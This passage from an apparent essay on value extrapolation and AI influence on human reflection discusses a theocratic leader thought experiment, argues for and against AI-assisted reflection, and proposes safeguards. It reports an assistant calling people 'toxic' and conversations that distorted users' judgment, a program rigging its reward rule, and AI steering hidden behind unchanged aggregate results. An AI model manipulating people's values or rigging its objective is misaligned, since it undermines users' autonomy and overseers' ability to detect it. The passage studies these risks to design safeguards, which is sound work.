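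In one thought experiment, the leader of a theocratic state gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. The question is whether an AI that served his preferences would put him through this or try to reshape the world to match his beliefs.

This is a good reason not to rely on idealisation to remove cruelty, but it does not show that the leader's values would survive idealisation. If he wants heretics to suffer only because he falsely believes that God demands it, an AI that worked out what he would want if he had only true beliefs would find that he no longer had a reason to want it. An AI that worked out how he would respond to the evidence might find that he explained it all away.

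The order in which the AI applies the clauses of CEV could also affect the result. If the AI first makes its model of the leader more like the man he wishes to be, the modeled leader may become too unwavering to learn anything from the facts. If it supplies the facts first, the modeled leader may stop wishing to be unwavering.

Yudkowsky (2004) is more hopeful, suggesting that terrorists capable of building such an AI might also be humble and morally cautious enough to include all of humanity in the extrapolation. Althaus and colleagues reply that a fanatical group could steal or adapt the technology without acquiring any humility.

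Suppose the AI talks to the leader for a year, and he becomes gentle and tolerant. Nearly everyone would welcome the change, but it would not show what he would have concluded on his own, or that his cruelty had never been terminal. An AI that persuasive might also be able to turn a gentle man into a fanatic. Someone who approves of the leader's conversion could defend it on the grounds that cruelty is wrong and his victims matter, without claiming that he had wanted to be gentle all along.

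### The case for helping people reflect

People often need help to form a considered moral view, so an AI that stays out of their moral thinking may leave them without one. Someone who has never thought about punishment, for example, may have no considered view of it for the AI to preserve. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites research in which people stated more stable preferences after prompts to consider trade-offs or other perspectives.

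An AI that refuses to help also shapes the result. The man will still hear from his relatives, his newspaper and whichever campaign has the most money. People with time, education and thoughtful friends may reflect well without the AI, but others may not. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also warns that holding people to their current values may keep them from transformative experiences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that AI systems will inevitably influence what people come to want, so we should measure and govern this influence.

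These are good arguments against silence, but they do not justify letting the AI choose freely how to help. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, are concerned about conversations with an AI that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. They do not object to every conversation that changes someone's behaviour. In some conversations, for example, Anthropic's assistant Claude labelled people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" without helping the users clarify their own values.

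Similarly, an AI could ask the man whether he would still want a murderer to suffer if nobody ever heard about the suffering, and let him answer. This gives him more say than if the AI told him what he really values, although the AI can still steer him by choosing its questions.

### Which safeguards would help?

Several AIs could extrapolate the same person's values independently, using different facts in different orders. If they disagreed, people would know that the procedure affected the answer. Agreement would be less informative if all the AIs gained from the same answer. For example, if three AIs each steered people towards a value that is easy to satisfy, with 95% success, all three would agree on it in about 86% of cases, even if only half of the people would have reached it under neutral inquiry. Separating the extrapolation from the action would therefore help, so that an AI gets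 no credit for finding a value that is easy to satisfy.

Checking only the overall results would not be enough to detect steering. In one example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it is rewarded for losing, which is much easier. The program is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, but it now tries to lose every game. An AI could likewise leave the share of people who settle on each value unchanged while giving many of them the wrong answer. Most conversations in a random sample from the models that targeted 2% of their users would also look harmless.

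Presenting arguments for both sides would reduce the influence an AI gains by choosing which case to make. Since the number of claims seems to matter so much, both sides should have the same space and time, and a third party should check their facts because listeners can't be expected to. Even then, someone has to choose which two positions to present.

Disclosure may do little to protect the person who receives it. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after a warning about the bias. A warning made no reliable difference in the conspiracy experiments either. A full record of the extrapolation would be more useful to an auditor, who could see which facts the AI left out, how many arguments it tried on each side and why it stopped, and could then repeat the extrapolation with different choices.

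Like Beth's approval of the values her brainwashers gave her, a person's approval after the extrapolation is weak evidence that the process was fair. Approval can also mislead in ordinary use of AI. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for distorting people's beliefs, value judgments or actions in fewer than one in a thousand. In separate data from users who had chosen to give feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion were rated positively more often than usual. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, not harm itself, but the ratings show that people can like a conversation that puts their judgment at risk.

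It would be better for the AI to ask the person to approve the process before it starts. She could see which topics the AI would cover, which sources it would use, how long the process would take and how she could leave. This would protect her from methods she objects to, but she cannot fully judge arguments she has not yet heard. A fanatic might accept only his own scripture as a source. Althaus and colleagues suggest that some fanatics might agree to neutral learning if someone presented it as a chance to prove themselves right.

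Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, which an AI passes only if the person would judge its behaviour at least as good as doing nothing from every state of mind they could reach. An AI that steered the vengeful woman towards mercy would fail if she now thought this worse than being left alone, even if she was later grateful. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The test guards well against unwanted influence, but it could also rule out a good education.

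Letting people stop or correct the process would make mistakes less harmful. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, since the AI can try to influence the modifications. People might still want to keep that power, because a process that nobody can change has to be right from the start.
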